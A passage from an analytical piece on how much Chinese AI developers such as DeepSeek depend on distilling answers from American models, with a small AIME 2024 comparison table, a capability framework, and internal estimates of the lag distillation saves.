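| Training of the smaller model | AIME 2024 score |
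|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% |
| Answers from the finished R1 model | 72.6% |

A strong laboratory could thus teach a large model to reason by trial and error, while the small model gained another 25.6 points from having a teacher. The teacher in this experiment was DeepSeek's own model, so the result is not direct evidence about Claude or GPT. V3 may also not be a clean starting point, since the agencies say it benefited from distilled American data. Still, the experiment is a reason to expect distillation to matter most to developers well behind their teachers. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

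tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into those that are homegrown, from domestic chips, talent and data, and those derived from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training environments and help from American models as well as distillation. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it is relatively easy to fix. Their division exposes a weakness in both sides' arguments. K3 could have depended heavily on distilled answers, rented Nvidia chips and original engineering all at once, and removing any of them might have made it much worse.

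In the same internal discussions in October, DeepSeek's researchers estimated that the gap with the best American models could widen to nine months if distillation became completely impossible, Parekh reports. They put the current gap at three to six months, so losing distillation would set them back another three to six. This is the most direct estimate of what distillation contributes, and it comes from people who would know what their laboratory uses. However, it is a guess that reached the public at third hand, and it assumes defenses far tighter than any developer has achieved. If it is roughly right, distillation helps DeepSeek a great deal, but the company would still be less than a year behind without it.
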